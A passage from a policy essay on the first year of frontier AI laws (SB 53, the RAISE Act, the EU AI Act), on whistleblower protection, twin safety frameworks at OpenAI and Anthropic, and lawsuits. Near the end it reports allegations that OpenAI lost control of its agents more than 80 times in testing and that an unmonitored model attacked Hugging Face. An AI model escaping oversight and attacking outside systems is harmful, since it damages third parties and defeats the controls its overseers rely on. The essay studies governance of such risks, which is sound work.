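SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter. This fills a gap in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which the company never promised that reports of breaches would reach the board.

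The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), critics object that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who notices an unmonitored test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, but not to outside evaluators. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October says the company fired him over how he communicated with the evaluator METR. Even if he is right, SB 53 might not protect those conversations. The RAISE Act has no section on protecting staff. In the EU, a separate whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act.

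### Thresholds remain the company's choice

SB 53 requires a framework to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", and the RAISE Act uses the same words. A company could therefore comply by clearly describing a biological threshold set so high that no foreseeable model would reach it. Moses notes that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

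The EU gives companies less discretion. Signatories write their own frameworks, but the AI Act also requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission can question whether the level of risk a company accepts satisfies the law. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

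New York may end up in between. Its new office could cite the words "in detail" to object to a vague framework, and it can adopt rules to implement the law. But the powers listed in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* mostly concern reporting and publication, so the office probably could not choose a threshold itself.

Fining a company for departing from its own framework also gives its lawyers a reason to remove the details that make the framework worth reading, because the more precise a promise is, the easier it is to prove a breach. A developer that says it will "apply appropriate safeguards" takes much less legal risk than one that promises at most one failure in 100 attempts.

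### Why companies keep two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate framework for regulators and kept their voluntary one. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code.

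| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Meeting "baseline legal requirements" |
| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Models | No dependence on a legal computing threshold | Models the laws cover, once released; internal use only "in some cases" |
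| Response at the highest level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment while residual risk is above acceptable levels |
| Revision | OpenAI decides | Yearly assessment; material changes published with reasons within 30 days |

The legal document is broader in some ways. It covers much smaller disasters and includes manipulation, a risk OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and defines no tiers for it, so this risk has no usable threshold.

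The two documents describe dangerous biological abilities almost identically, but the Preparedness Framework ties particular duties to its High and Critical levels, while the corresponding tiers in the legal document have no specific safeguards and no explicit requirement to halt. In the Astra case, OpenAI could therefore argue that it had broken no promise in the document California can enforce, even if its partial pause in August 2026 fell short of the halt clause in the Preparedness Framework.

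That argument may not succeed. The legal document states that OpenAI may approve continued development where residual risk is acceptable, which implies some limit on development where it is not. It also refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions. A prosecutor could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the legal framework, but this argument appears to be untested.

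Anthropic separated its legal and voluntary rules earlier, in December 2025, when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could exceed or differ from the law. The compliance framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control. Here, too, the law seems to have broadened what the written rules cover, because the Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for cyber offence when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

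The best argument for having two documents is that a single one would probably contain weaker commitments. If the Preparedness Framework had been enforceable, OpenAI's lawyers might have removed the halt clause before anyone needed it, and the public would have had no clear text to compare with the company's conduct in August. A voluntary document also lets a company try out a rule that may prove unworkable.

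So far, however, the split shows little sign of producing more ambitious promises to stop. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause two months after publishing its compliance document, and OpenAI has kept its newer alignment requirements out of both frameworks. The split may not have caused either choice. Anthropic gave other reasons for its rewrite, and SB 53 would have allowed the change even in an enforceable document if the company published a justification within 30 days.

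On balance, the arrangement limits enforceable duties more than it protects ambitious commitments. OpenAI explicitly makes its most demanding promise, to halt development, only in the document it can break without a penalty under SB 53's requirement that companies follow their own frameworks. The ban on misleading statements still covers the voluntary documents to some extent. A company that published a halt clause it never meant to follow would be taking a legal risk, but one that meant the promise and later changed its mind would probably be safe.

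A law could close the gap by requiring companies to include in the legal framework every rule they use to approve a release, but this would also encourage them to have fewer rules. To prevent that, a legislature would have to specify some of the content itself, starting with a condition for stopping.

### The first year of enforcement

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. This should help governments avoid both regulating too early, with rules that don't work, and waiting until after serious harm.

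A year after Newsom signed SB 53, many basic choices remained open. Ziosi and co-authors include among them which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want California to build its evaluation capacity, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. These are large gaps for a system that depends on verification. SB 53 gives the state summaries and reports but no power of its own to inspect a laboratory or test a model.

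The study is mainly a guide to implementation, so it offers little evidence on whether the law has changed what companies do. It discloses that some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in that question. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser now works at OpenAI. The move to the California office may improve implementation.

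California is already considering measures beyond SB 53. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November what to do about mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. Moses also describes a new law that creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, but no California law yet requires developers to hire one.

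By early December, the European Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. It is not known whether it has used them against a frontier developer. It may take time to find out, because a request for information can change a company's behaviour without becoming public.

American states have been more visible, mostly through older consumer protection laws. Florida's attorney general filed what his office calls the first state lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By mid-November, at least eight states were suing the company over harm from its chatbot, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide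 (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person responsible for a mass school shooting (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

These cases could be costly for OpenAI, but they mostly concern how a released product affects its users. They are poor tests of whether the company follows its rules on catastrophic risk.

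California's own suit, filed in San Francisco on 16 November, comes much closer. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from those practices.

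According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The public learned this number through an investigation. Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had already reported any of these incidents to the state.

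The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case. The older laws give the state an advantage because it can rely on anything OpenAI told the public, including in a voluntary document. Keeping two frameworks therefore protects the company less than it would if SB 53 were the only law that applied.

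The legal framework may not help OpenAI much either. Less than two months before disclosing the attack, the company stated in a published document that "environments are continuously monitored" and that models run in isolation, with outgoing connections restricted by default. Yet its chief scientist later said that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. The company could reply that these passages are about protecting model weights, and that the document covers internal models only in some cases. Whether either passage was misleading would depend on how broadly a court read it.

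OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. Both points may matter when a judge decides what changes to order, but neither addresses the allegation that the company's earlier statements were misleading. The company could also have been unusually open with the public while withholding records from the attorney general. In early December, the case was still at its opening stage and the state's claims were unproven.
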